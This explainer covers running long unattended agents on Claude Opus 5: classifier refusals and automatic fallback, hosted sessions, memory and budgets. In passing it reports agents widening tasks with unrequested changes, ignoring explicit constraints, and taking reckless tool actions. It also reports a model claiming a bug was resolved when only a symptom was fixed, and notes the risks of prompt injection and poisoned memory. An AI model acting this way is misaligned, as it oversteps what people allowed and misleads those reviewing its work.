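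Turn-scoped system messages, which Anthropic released in beta on 1 September 2026, reach the model only until the next user message or set of tool results arrives. To create one, the developer adds `"clear_at": "next_user_message"` to a system message and sends the header `mid-conversation-system-clear-at-2026-08-21`. Once the message expires, the API leaves it out of the prompt and doesn't charge for it, but it stays in the stored history and the harness must keep sending it unchanged. These messages can contain only text, so they cannot make a tool available for a single turn.

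The money saved is small, because rereading all those accumulated reminders from the cache would cost about $0.12 over the whole run. The greater benefit is that the model receives one current reminder instead of a hundred copies, some of which may be out of date.

### Caching short prompts and sending less

Opus 5 can cache prompts of 512 tokens or more, while Opus 4.8 needs at least 1,024. The lower minimum makes little difference to a long conversation, which passes either limit within a few turns, but it matters more for short prompts that a service sends many times, such as instructions for sorting support tickets. Sending a 700-token prompt a million times costs $3,500 at Opus 5's normal input price and about $350 from the cache, as long as requests are frequent enough to keep the cache active. Opus 4.8 would process the same prompt at full price, without returning a warning that it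 was too short to cache.

Caching reduces the cost of processing a long history, but the harness still has to send the history with each request. With message threads, in beta since 2 November 2026, the API keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers and the harness sends only the new messages, using the header `message-threads-2026-08-12`. Anthropic says this makes requests smaller and shortens the delay before the model starts to reply. Its announcement doesn't mention a discount on tokens.

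A thread expires five minutes after its last request, as the default cache does, so a harness whose tools may run for longer should keep its own copy of the conversation. The prompt cache keeps only the processed form of a prompt, in memory, but a thread stores the conversation itself, which Anthropic deletes within an hour of the thread's last use. Companies with strict rules on confidential material may need to check that their rules allow this before turning threads on. The beta is available on Anthropic's own API, its AWS and Google Cloud versions, and Microsoft Foundry. The announcement does not list Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google runs itself.

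## Automatic fallback when a safety classifier blocks a request

A refusal can halt a long unattended job. In a chat, the user can reword the question within seconds, but an agent working overnight has nobody to do that, so the job stops until morning unless its harness can handle refusals. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

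Long runs also give the classifiers more content to check. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, memory and content from connected services. Suppose an agent updating old libraries in a company's software overnight opens a public security notice that contains sample attack code. The notice could trigger a block even though nobody at the company typed anything suspicious. It also stays in the conversation, so every later request contains it.

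### How a block reaches the harness

Opus 5's cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the decision to block is based on both results. Anthropic weighted the training examples for these classifiers toward long agent tasks, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

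The API reports a block as a normal response with the stop reason `"refusal"`. The `stop_details` field gives the category and a short explanation. The table lists the categories from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, with the billing rules that have applied since September 2026.

| Category | What can trigger it | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Developing malware or exploits | No |
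| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Helping to build competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

The category can be empty, so the harness should check the stop reason, not the category, to detect a block. A blocked request still returns HTTP code 200, which means success, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. If the block comes partway through a reply, the harness should discard the partial output, which may include an incomplete tool call.

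Resending the same request to the same model rarely helps, because the flagged text is still in the history and triggers the block again (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The harness can instead stop and wait for a person, edit the conversation, or try another model.

### What the cyber classifiers block

Opus 5's classifiers allow secure coding, triaging security problems and searching source code for vulnerabilities. They block penetration testing, generating exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Anthropic treats the two kinds of search differently because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

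Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This forecast came from Anthropic's own tests and doesn't include an absolute rate. It also doesn't cover Opus 4.8, whose classifiers catch harmful cyber activity far less often than Opus 5's. A penetration-testing agent that ran without trouble on Opus 4.8 may therefore stop working after an upgrade.

Companies and researchers with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Opus 5.5 is not in the program, which gives some security teams a reason to stay on Opus 5.

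#### False alarms

Many of the complaints about false alarms date from Fable 5's release in June. *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, a user's post that the security site OffSeq republished, was about blocks on software security research. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust reported blocks during routine programming, sometimes when their files contained words such as "hook" or "unsafe" (an ordinary keyword in Rust). Biologists had similar trouble. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a block.

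*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Fable 5's frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among the complaints that Opus 5 addressed. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did.

False positives are probably still more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic says it charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, and `cyber` is not one of them. This matters especially for Opus 5, because cyber blocks are the main kind its users can expect.

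### The fallbacks parameter and its default mode

Most of the automatic fallback feature was already six weeks old when Anthropic's launch post presented it as a new beta. The `fallbacks` parameter arrived with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It let a developer list up to three replacement models for the API to try in order if a classifier blocked the request. At first, the API only allowed switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

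On 24 July Anthropic extended fallback to Opus 5 and added a `"default"` mode, in which the API chooses the replacement according to the refusal category. The developer sends the beta header `server-side-fallback-2026-07-01` and adds one line to the request:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5",
  "max_tokens": 64000,
  "fallbacks": "default",
  "messages": [ ... ]
}
```

With the default mode, developers don't have to update a list whenever Anthropic changes its recommendations. A named list suits a team that has tested a particular replacement and wants no other. The choice makes little difference for Opus 5 so far, because Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted replacement.

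The main routes are below. Those for Opus 5.5 are the ones that Anthropic gives for its apps.

| Model | Blocked topic | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 | Biology | Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 before 24 July) |
| Opus 5.5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology, or frontier language model development | Opus 5 |
| All of these | Extraction of the model's reasoning | None |

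Biology requests blocked on Fable 5 can fall back to Opus 5 because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able to help with dangerous research. For the same reason, Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's and does not pass biology questions to a fallback model. Opus 5 has no classifier for frontier language model development.

#### The overnight job with fallback on

With the default mode on, the library update from the earlier example could continue like this:

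1. The harness sends Opus 5 a request that includes the security notice.
2. The classifiers flag the attack code before Opus 5 writes anything.
3. The API finds the recommended replacement for the `cyber` category and runs the same request on Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 replies with a tool call. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model and begins with a `fallback` block, which records both models and the category.
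5. The harness runs the tool and addresses its next request to Opus 5 as usual. The API sends it straight to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls the last step sticky routing. The API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, so that it doesn't repeat an attempt that would probably fail. It identifies the conversation by a hash of its beginning and doesn't store the text. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the harness has to handle the case where the API tries Opus 5 again.

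#### Claude's apps and the API

By default, Claude's apps, including Claude Code, automatically switch to a weaker model when a request is flagged. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, which makes that setting a poor choice for overnight jobs.

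On the API, fallback is off by default. There is no account-wide switch, so developers turn it on by including a parameter in each request. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to check all code that builds requests, because retry buttons and background jobs often build their own and can leave the parameter out. Subagents' requests need the parameter too. If one agent in a group receives a refusal, only that agent moves to the replacement model.

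### Where fallback does not work

Even with fallback on, a blocked request is still refused if its refusal category has no recommended replacement model. Anthropic's launch post overstated the feature by saying that API requests always go to the best available model instead of being blocked.

Agents can trigger a `reasoning_extraction` block by accident, because some harnesses ask the model to fill in a "reasoning" field in a tool call or to keep a log of its private notes. The instruction may be in a tool description, where it is easy to miss. Developers can avoid the block by asking for a short explanation or a summary of the actions taken, and can turn on thinking summaries if they need more.

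Fallback also fails or needs extra work in these cases:

- **Busy models.** A rate limit, overload or server error on Opus 5 does not trigger fallback. If Opus 4.8 is the busy one, the API returns the original refusal and suggests a model to retry.
- **Batch jobs.** The half-price batch service rejects items that include `fallbacks`. It marks a refused item as "succeeded", so the developer has to find these items by their stop reason and send them again.
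- **Other platforms.** In June, fallback worked only on Anthropic's own API and its AWS version. Anthropic later added the Google Cloud version that it manages itself. Elsewhere, Anthropic's software libraries can do the retry from the developer's side.
- **Tools on Anthropic's servers.** The June edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warned that if web search or code execution had already run within a request, the API returned the refusal without trying another model. Tools that the harness runs itself were not affected.
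- **Unsupported features.** When a developer names the replacement, the request must be valid for both models. Per-message effort, for example, covered Opus 5 but not Opus 4.8 when Anthropic released it, so a harness that uses both features needs testing.

Third-party harnesses may report refusals under another name. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, the stop reason becomes `"content_filter"`, and developers set the replacement models in the `fallback_models` field.

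### What a fallback costs

When Opus 5 came out, a refusal before any output was free. Since September, Anthropic has charged for these refusals in three of the five categories, to make repeated attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. Such a refusal in the `cyber` category is still free, but it now counts against the rate limit. If the classifier blocks a reply partway through, the developer pays for the input and the output so far. The replacement model's answer is billed separately at that model's rates, which for Opus 4.8 are the same as for Opus 5.

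The larger potential cost is that Opus 4.8 has to process the whole conversation again, because each model has its own prompt cache. Anthropic refunds the extra cost through a fallback credit, so the developer pays only the cache-read price for the history.

Server-side fallback and Anthropic's software libraries apply the credit automatically. Developers who write their own retry have to return a token from the refusal within five minutes, and the prompt, tools and most beta headers must match the refused request exactly. They lose the credit if they remove old thinking blocks from the request.

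### When a weaker model takes over

Fallback keeps a run going by giving part of it to a less capable model. In the overnight example, one security notice could put Opus 4.8 on ordinary library updates for an hour, though no classifier would have blocked those updates on their own. After the hour, the API may try Opus 5 again, get blocked because the same notice is still in the history, and return to Opus 4.8. Compaction probably also ends the sticky routing, because it changes the beginning of the conversation. A long run may therefore change models several times.

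The weaker model, Opus 4.8, also behaves worse. When Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Opus 5 with fallback switched on, in about 1,000 investigations per model, several scores got worse. Anthropic calls the decline small and argues that the whole system is still safer because Opus 4.8 can give an attacker less help. That argument is reasonable for misuse, but it is little help to a developer whose harmless job the classifier flagged by mistake. In the same system card, Opus 4.8 takes reckless actions with tools more often than Opus 5, which is a drawback when it takes over unsupervised work.

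When a replacement model takes over, the API drops any earlier thinking blocks that the model can't read and doesn't charge for them. For example, Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's thinking, and a harness should allow for a similar loss when Opus 4.8 takes over from another model. The replacement then has only the visible text and tool results to work from.

When a classifier blocks a streamed reply partway through, the harness must also depart from the rule of returning every reply unchanged. The reply contains the first model's unfinished output, a `fallback` block and the second model's continuation. Before the next request, the harness must remove the thinking and any unfinished calls to its own tools that come before the `fallback` block, but keep the text and leave the `fallback` block where it is. Without streaming, the API omits the unfinished output and the second model starts its answer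 from the beginning.

Opus 4.8 does not think by default, so a request with no thinking field may run without thinking after a fallback, which can widen the gap between the models. Explicitly setting thinking to adaptive avoids this and changes nothing on Opus 5.

#### Recording which model answered

The `model` field in each response identifies the model that answered. A developer who records only the requested model will credit Opus 5 with work that Opus 4.8 did. The `fallback` block is a less reliable sign because it is missing from turns that sticky routing sends straight to the replacement. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt and labels a replacement model's attempt `fallback_message`. Anthropic suggests logging refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alert when the two counts diverge, since the difference is the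 number of refused requests that went unanswered.

Developers can do this because fallbacks are visible. At first, one safeguard on Fable 5 made the model less effective at helping with frontier language model development without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible, while warning that false positives might rise. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop that category of refusals entirely.

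With a log, a team can review the steps Opus 4.8 took or rerun them on Opus 5 once the flagged text is out of the conversation. For steps that are hard to undo, such as changing a live database, the harness can leave `fallbacks` out of the request and wait for a person if the request is refused.

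## Hosted sessions, memory, budgets and computer use

Besides a model and a harness, an agent that runs for hours needs a computer to run code on, storage that persists through pauses, a way for people to start and watch it, a spending limit, and a way to continue when its context window fills. Developers can build all this themselves or use Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents.

Anthropic's release notes show that most of its tools for hosted sessions, memory, budgets and computer use came out in the months before Opus 5 or the weeks after. Anthropic did not launch any of them with the model.

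| Date in 2026 | Addition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Compaction in the API | Summarises old turns |
| 8 April | Claude Managed Agents | Hosts agents |
| 23 April | Memory stores | Keep notes between sessions |
| 6 May | Dreams, first webhooks | Tidy memory; report events |
| 28 May | Workflows in Claude Code | Run plans with many steps |
| 9 June | Scheduled runs | Start sessions on a timetable |
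| 22 July | Effort setting, initial events, more webhooks | Configure, start and watch hosted agents |
| **24 July** | **Claude Opus 5** | |
| 1 August | Dreams on Opus 5 | |
| 7 August | Session budgets, advisors | Cap spending; consult another model |
| 19 August | Computer and browser toolsets | Operate a desktop or web pages |

### How Managed Agents works

Suppose a company wants an agent to update old software libraries every night. Following Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, its developer would take four steps:

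1. Create an agent, which here means a saved configuration: the model, the system prompt and the tools. The developer does this once and reuses it.
2. Create an environment, which determines where the agent's code runs. This can be a sandbox (an isolated computer) on Anthropic's servers or on the company's own.
3. Start a session, which is one running instance of the agent working on one task.
4. Exchange events with the session. Events are the messages that pass in each direction, such as instructions, tool results and status updates. The developer can send more of them to redirect the agent, or interrupt it.

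The harness runs separately from the sandbox, where the agent's code executes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the two are connected by a log of every model call, tool call and result, and that the service only adds to this log. The model can therefore start reasoning before the sandbox exists, the company's credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a developer can reconstruct the whole run afterwards.

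Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for hosted sessions, on top of token costs, so a session that is active for 24 hours costs an extra $1.92.

Privacy is a bigger drawback, because Managed Agents stores transcripts until the customer deletes them, even though Opus 5 itself requires no data retention. The service does not qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement or for its agreement covering US health data. Running the sandbox on the customer's own servers does not change this, because Anthropic still stores the session history. A company that needs zero retention has to host the entire service itself, which Anthropic allows.

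### Starting and watching a run

On 22 July, two days before Opus 5 came out, Anthropic added an effort setting to hosted agents and made sessions quicker to start. A single request can now create a session, supply up to 50 initial events and start the agent working. Each event is either a user message or a definition of the outcome the agent should reach.

Anthropic also extended its webhooks that day. A webhook is a message the service sends to the developer's server when something happens, so the developer's program doesn't have to keep checking. Webhooks already covered sessions and failed scheduled runs, and the July update added environments and memory stores.

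The developer would run the nightly library update as a scheduled deployment, which starts a new session at set times. Somebody still has to handle approvals, but Anthropic says that since 10 September developers have been able to let the server evaluate each tool call and run it, deny it or pause for a person. A pause, like a refusal, can leave an overnight job waiting until morning.

### Compaction and what it can lose

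Compaction summarises older turns to keep a long session within the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives another reason to use it: the quality of the model's replies declines as a conversation grows. It can therefore make sense to compact long before the window is full.

Managed Agents compacts conversations automatically. Developers who write their own harness can choose between two methods, both in beta. With the older method, they set a threshold, which must be at least 50,000 input tokens according to AWS's *Compaction*. When a request passes the threshold, the API pauses to write a summary of the conversation, then drops everything before the summary.

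With the newer method, which Anthropic released on 14 September, the harness can request a summary at any time and then send it in place of the old messages. The agent can keep working in the meantime, and the harness can keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic recommends this method wherever it is available.

Compacting 200,000 tokens of cached history into a 5,000-token summary costs about $0.26 on Opus 5. Every later turn then costs almost $0.10 less, so the compaction pays for itself within three turns.

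The main drawback of summarizing the agent's context is that it can lose information. Suppose the agent installs version 4 of a library in its second hour, finds that it breaks the payment page, and returns to version 3. If the summary records only that the library is at version 3, the agent may decide that the library is out of date and install version 4 again. In Managed Agents, the developer can still find the failed attempt in the session's event history, but it is no longer in the agent's context.

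Developers can reduce this risk by controlling what the summary includes. On the API, they can replace Anthropic's default summarisation prompt with their own. In Claude Code, they can add a standing instruction to the project file, such as "preserve the list of modified files and the test commands". UK AISI's *Compaction* describes another safeguard in the evaluation framework Inspect. By default, Inspect compacts when the context window is 90% full, and if a memory tool is available, it first warns the model to save important content.

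Some runs don't need a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results or thinking according to fixed rules and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. It suits an agent that reads many files once and doesn't need them again. But it can also clear a result that still matters, because the rules don't take relevance into account.

Managed Agents also keeps very large tool results out of the context. If a tool returns more than 100,000 characters (about 25,000 tokens), the service saves the output to a file and gives the model a short preview and the file's location.

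### Memory stores

Compaction helps within a session, but each new session starts with an empty context. Without memory, the library agent could repeat Monday's failed update on Tuesday. A memory store is a collection of text files that carries information from one session to the next.

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the memory store appears in the sandbox as a folder, which the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. Anthropic adds the folder's location and a description of its contents to the system prompt. For example, the agent could save a note on Monday that version 4 breaks the payment page, then read it on Tuesday before starting.

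A session can use up to eight stores, which the developer must attach when the session starts. Each store holds up to 10,000 memories. Once a store is full, the agent can still edit existing notes but cannot add new ones.

Several agents can share a store, so a false note, or an instruction that an attacker tricked an agent into saving, could affect every later session that reads it. Agents can write to a store by default, but developers can make it read-only. It makes sense to keep company rules in a read-only store and the agent's own notes in a separate, writable one.

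Every change to a memory creates a new version. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the log shows which agent and session a memory came from, so a developer can trace a bad note to its source. To undo a change, the developer copies the earlier text back. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, so a team that needs a longer record has to export them.

#### Dreams

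An agent that adds notes every night will eventually have duplicates and contradictions in its memory. A dream is a separate job in which a model reads a memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised copy of the store. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts.

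The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare it with the new one. This review is worth doing because the latest entry is not always the correct one and the added patterns are the model's own inferences. The developer can then attach the new store to future sessions if it is better, or discard it if it is not.

A dream takes minutes to a few hours, and Anthropic charges the chosen model's normal token rates. If Opus 5 reads 20 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each once, the input alone costs about $20 without caching. Dreams are still a research preview, and developers have to request access.

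### Session budgets

An unattended agent can keep spending money without making progress. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide in Anthropic's Claude Cookbook, gives the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. Since 7 August, developers have been able to cap spending on each Managed Agents session.

According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the service adds up the cost of the session's tokens, running time and web searches (at $10 per thousand) and checks the total against the cap before each model request. When the total reaches the cap, the session pauses with the stop reason `budget_reached`. Its history and files remain, and raising or removing the cap resumes the work automatically.

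A session can exceed its cap because the service lets a request finish once it has started. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent cap pauses at 53 cents. The excess can be larger on a long run. An Opus 5 request that reads 200,000 tokens from the cache and generates 20,000 costs $0.60. If several subagents are working, each may finish one more request.

Three other details can catch developers out:

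- They can set a budget only when they create the session. A run that turns out to be expensive cannot get one later.
- The service counts list prices, so a company with a discount reaches the cap before it has spent that amount.
- A budget on a scheduled deployment applies to each run separately. A $20 cap on a nightly job still allows about $600 a month.

The pause can also come at a bad moment, such as halfway through a set of related edits. Task budgets, an older beta feature of the API, instead give the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so it can prioritise and finish in an orderly way. But a task budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it.

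### Advisors

An advisor is a second model that the main agent can consult while it works. It must be at least as capable as the agent's own model. Developers can then run most of the work on a cheaper model and pay for a stronger one only at difficult points. Anthropic introduced an advisor tool for the API in April and brought advisors to Managed Agents on 7 August.

An Opus 5 agent could, for example, ask Fable 5 to review its plan before it changes a database. If Fable 5 read 50,000 tokens and wrote 1,000, the consultation would cost $0.55 without caching and count towards the session's budget. Anthropic says this brings the quality of long tasks close to that of using the advisor model throughout, but its release notes include no figures for Opus 5.

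### Computer use and browser use

Many business systems have no API, so an agent has to use them through the screen as a person would. On 19 August Anthropic released a computer use toolset and a browser toolset for this, both of which work with Opus 5. The browser toolset was new. Computer use was already in beta, and the August version made it a finished feature.

| | Computer use | Browser use |
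|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole desktop | Web pages |
| What the model receives | Screenshots | Page text and structure, and screenshots |
| How it picks a target | Screen coordinates | A label for the element, or coordinates |
| Number of tools | 17 | 27, plus 4 optional |

Computer use and browser use differ mainly in how the model finds things. To press a search button with computer use, the model has to find it in a screenshot and give the coordinates of a point on it. With browser use, it can request a list of the page's elements, where the button might be labeled `ref_4`, and then click `ref_4`. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* notes that a label still works when the layout shifts, and that reading the page's structure often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot. Some content, such as a chart drawn as a single image, has no useful structure, so the model has to use coordinates for it even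 with browser use.

Both toolsets allow batch actions, in which the model requests several steps in one reply, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. This saves turns, but later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so the harness has to run them in order and stop at the first failure. Because a batch could fill in a form and submit it in one turn, developers who want a person to approve important actions need to check each step before it runs instead of checking once per reply.

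The model sometimes assumes, without checking, that an action worked. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after every step and confirm the result, which makes runs slower but more reliable. Web pages can contain prompt injections, so Anthropic advises keeping the agent away from sensitive accounts.

Neither toolset works in Managed Agents. The developer has to supply the desktop or browser and run the loop, a significant gap in a service meant to save that work. Since 7 October, Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries have included beta code that runs the loop, but the developer still has to connect it to a browser or desktop.

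### What Opus 5 lacked

Anthropic's migration guide lists two Opus 4.8 features that Opus 5 lacked. One was Priority Tier, a service level for customers who commit to buying capacity in advance. The other was the web fetch tool, which retrieves the full content of a web page or PDF from its address.

The lack of web fetch matters more for research agents. Opus 5 could still search the web, but an agent that relied on web fetch to read long documents needed a replacement, such as the browser toolset or a command that downloads the page. It is less clear whether web fetch works with Opus 5 in Managed Agents. Anthropic's overview lists it as a built-in tool and says the service supports all models, with no exception mentioned for Opus 5. A team that needs the tool there should test it first.

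### Keeping Claude Code running until a check passes

A coding agent can stop too early because the work looks finished when it isn't. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends giving the agent a check that clearly passes or fails, such as a set of tests. Claude Code has two functions that keep a session going until the check passes:

- **`/goal`** sets a condition for the session. A separate evaluator checks the condition after every turn, and the agent continues until it is met. If the agent stalls, Claude Code eventually stops the run with the goal still unmet.
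- **A Stop hook** runs the developer's own script whenever the agent tries to finish. If the script fails, the agent has to continue. After eight failures in a row, Claude Code lets it stop anyway.

The Stop hook is the stricter of the two because a script decides the result. But both functions eventually let a run end even if the check hasn't passed, so the developer should run the check again in the morning. The check also has to cover what matters. If no test covers the payment page, the agent can break that page and still pass.

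Workflows, which suit larger jobs, are programs that divide work among many agents in phases and combine their results. In one phase, a fresh model can try to disprove another phase's findings, so that the agent that did the work doesn't also grade it. Anthropic released workflows in Claude Code as a research preview with Opus 4.8 and brought them to Managed Agents on 9 October, for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents.

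If a run goes wrong, Claude Code can restore the files from snapshots that it takes before each edit. The snapshots cover only changes made with its own editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, the developer needs a separate backup or version control such as Git to recover it.

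## How Opus 5 checks its work, delegates and widens tasks

Developers can set up checks in Claude Code with goals and Stop hooks, and Opus 5 also checks its work without being told to. It runs what it has built, looks at the result and tries again if something is wrong. Anthropic's claim that the model needs less supervision depends heavily on this behaviour, because an agent that finds its own mistakes needs fewer corrections from a person. But Opus 5 tends to do more than a task needs, which can mean repeated checks, unrequested changes, extra subagents and long reports.

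### Three examples from the launch

One of three examples of the model's thoroughness in Anthropic's launch post comes from Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 hard technical tasks. Opus 5 was given a drawing of a machine part and had to write code that rebuilt it as a 3D model in FreeCAD, a design program. The task deliberately gave the model no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own computer vision pipeline, a chain of programs that worked out the part's geometry from the image's pixel values, and reconstructed the whole part. It did this repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup managed it in five attempts.

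Opus 5 succeeded more than once, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The example shows that the model can build a tool it lacks instead of giving up. But this is one of 74 tasks, and Opus 5 earned less than half of the available marks across all of them. The example also doesn't show whether the model knows when to stop. Getting around the missing viewer was the point of the exercise, but in a company's systems a missing tool may be a restriction that the agent should respect.

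The second example is a real bug in a popular open-source package manager, a program that installs and updates software libraries. Opus 5 found the root cause and fixed a rare case that the community's patch had missed. A competing model fixed only the visible symptom, then reported the bug resolved. The community's patch is a useful comparison because human developers wrote it for the same bug. However, Anthropic doesn't name the package manager or the other model, or say how many bugs it tried, and one bug can't show how often Opus 5 itself fixes only the symptom.

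In the third example, an engineer at a trading firm needed a feed of market data from a new exchange. Opus 5 built it in one session, though earlier models had failed even with detailed plans from the engineer. Opus 5 found no live feed to check its code against, so it wrote a test program to confirm that the code read the exchange's data correctly. Of the three examples, this is the closest to a long unattended job, where a ready-made check is often missing.

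A self-built test can miss errors, though, because the model writes the code and the test from the same understanding of the data. If it assumes that prices arrive in dollars when they arrive in cents, the test will pass and the feed will still be wrong. Only real data from the exchange would reveal the error.

Anthropic chose all three examples, and all three are successes. A proper measurement would count the model's mistakes, how many it caught before handing over the work, and how often it approved faulty work. Anthropic published no such count for Opus 5. The closest evidence is BenchCAD, a test in the system card in which the model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes code to reproduce it. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

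| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Opus 5 was slightly behind Mythos 5 without tools and far ahead with them. Anthropic links the improvement to tools that let the model check its intermediate results visually. The tools also help it measure the original pictures, so checking probably explains only part of the gain. Opus 5 doesn't always gain more from tools than its predecessor. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, tools added 53 percentage points to Opus 5's score and 58 to Opus 4.8's.

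Self-checking works best when the model has something to check its work with, such as a test suite, sample data or a browser for opening a page it has built. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving agents such tools as their tasks get longer, since nobody is there to confirm the work along the way.

### Repeated checking

Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to verify their answers before finishing, and Opus 5 is the only exception it names. Opus 5 already checks its work, so an old "double-check your answer" instruction makes it check again, which adds tokens and delay. Anthropic calls this over-verification.

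The remedy is to delete these instructions instead of rewording them. Anthropic's advice also covers instructions to verify work with a subagent and extra checking steps that a harness added for older models. Deleting them should work because the model already checks its work, and the instructions add more checking on top. If an agent with 100,000 tokens of cached history takes an extra turn to recheck each of 40 edits, writing 5,000 tokens each time, each recheck costs about $0.18 on Opus 5. The instruction therefore adds about $7 to the run.

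Anthropic says that deleting the instructions doesn't reduce quality, but it gives no figures. Reports from its staff before the release support the claim. They described loops in which Opus 5 kept reconsidering or re-verifying its answer, especially at higher effort, so lowering the effort may help too. Opus 4.8 had a similar problem during training, and at one point it changed its answer ten or more times in over 10% of episodes. For Opus 5, that share never exceeded 4%.

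Developers should still keep their tests. A script that runs the test suite gives the model new information, while a reminder to double-check mostly makes it reread what it already has. Tests also catch cases where the model reports success too early.

Deleting the self-check reminders from an Opus 5 prompt also removes them for Opus 4.8, which takes over if fallback is on and a safety classifier blocks a request. Anthropic still recommends the reminders for other models, so the harness can add them back in a system message when it detects the change of model.

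### Unrequested changes

Opus 5 sometimes adds steps that nobody asked for, or decides for itself what the task should be. For example, an agent asked to update one library might also reorganise the code that uses it. The extra changes may be improvements, but someone has to review them, and each one could break something. In an unattended run, the agent may build on them for hours before anyone reviews them.

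The clearest measurement comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. It was built by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Each solution has to pass hidden tests, and a separate model grades code quality and penalises changes outside the task. Opus 5 scored highest, 53.4%, at medium effort, and its score fell at effort levels above high. Anthropic found that at those levels the model made more changes than the task required, such as tidying other parts of the code.

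Adding a short instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic concludes that the drop is not mainly due to limits in the model's ability. That conclusion is reasonable, but a developer who doesn't know about the problem will pay for higher effort and get a worse result.

Anthropic suggests telling the model to "deliver what was asked, at the scope intended", and to make routine decisions itself, asking only when different readings of the request would lead to substantially different work. If the model sees a better approach, it should mention it in a sentence and carry on with the original task. This helps because the model often cannot tell from the code whether the owner would welcome a clean-up, and with this instruction it doesn't have to guess.

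Opus 5 can also follow limits too literally. If a code review prompt asks only for serious problems, it may leave out real bugs. Anthropic suggests asking for every problem and filtering the list in a separate step. At other times Opus 5 ignores limits. In Anthropic's audit, it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did. If an unwanted change would be damaging, it is safer to withhold the tool that makes it possible.

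Anthropic reports progress on this with the next model, Opus 5.5. It asked Opus 5.5 to cut loading times across every page of a web app, and the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved. A check that measured only loading time would have missed the changes in behavior.

### Long answers and running commentary

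Opus 5 writes longer answers and files than earlier Opus models, and it comments more during a run. It tends to announce what it is about to do, and it points out corrections to its earlier statements more often than previous models did.

Like thinking, this commentary stays in the history and costs money again on every later turn. If Opus 5 writes 300 tokens of commentary in each of a hundred turns, writing the text costs $0.75 and rereading it from the cache costs about the same. The bigger problem is probably the time someone has to spend finding the important parts the next morning.

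Anthropic recommends describing the updates that the user wants to see:

- One sentence before the first tool call, saying what the agent is about to do.
- A brief update only when it finds something important or changes direction.
- A final report that begins with the outcome.
- A correction only when the mistake would affect the user's code, conclusions or decisions.

Examples of good updates tend to work better than a list of things to avoid. This makes sense because a description of the right update shows what the model can leave out, which "be brief" doesn't specify. For files, Anthropic's sample instruction is to include the substance without filler sections or repeated summaries.

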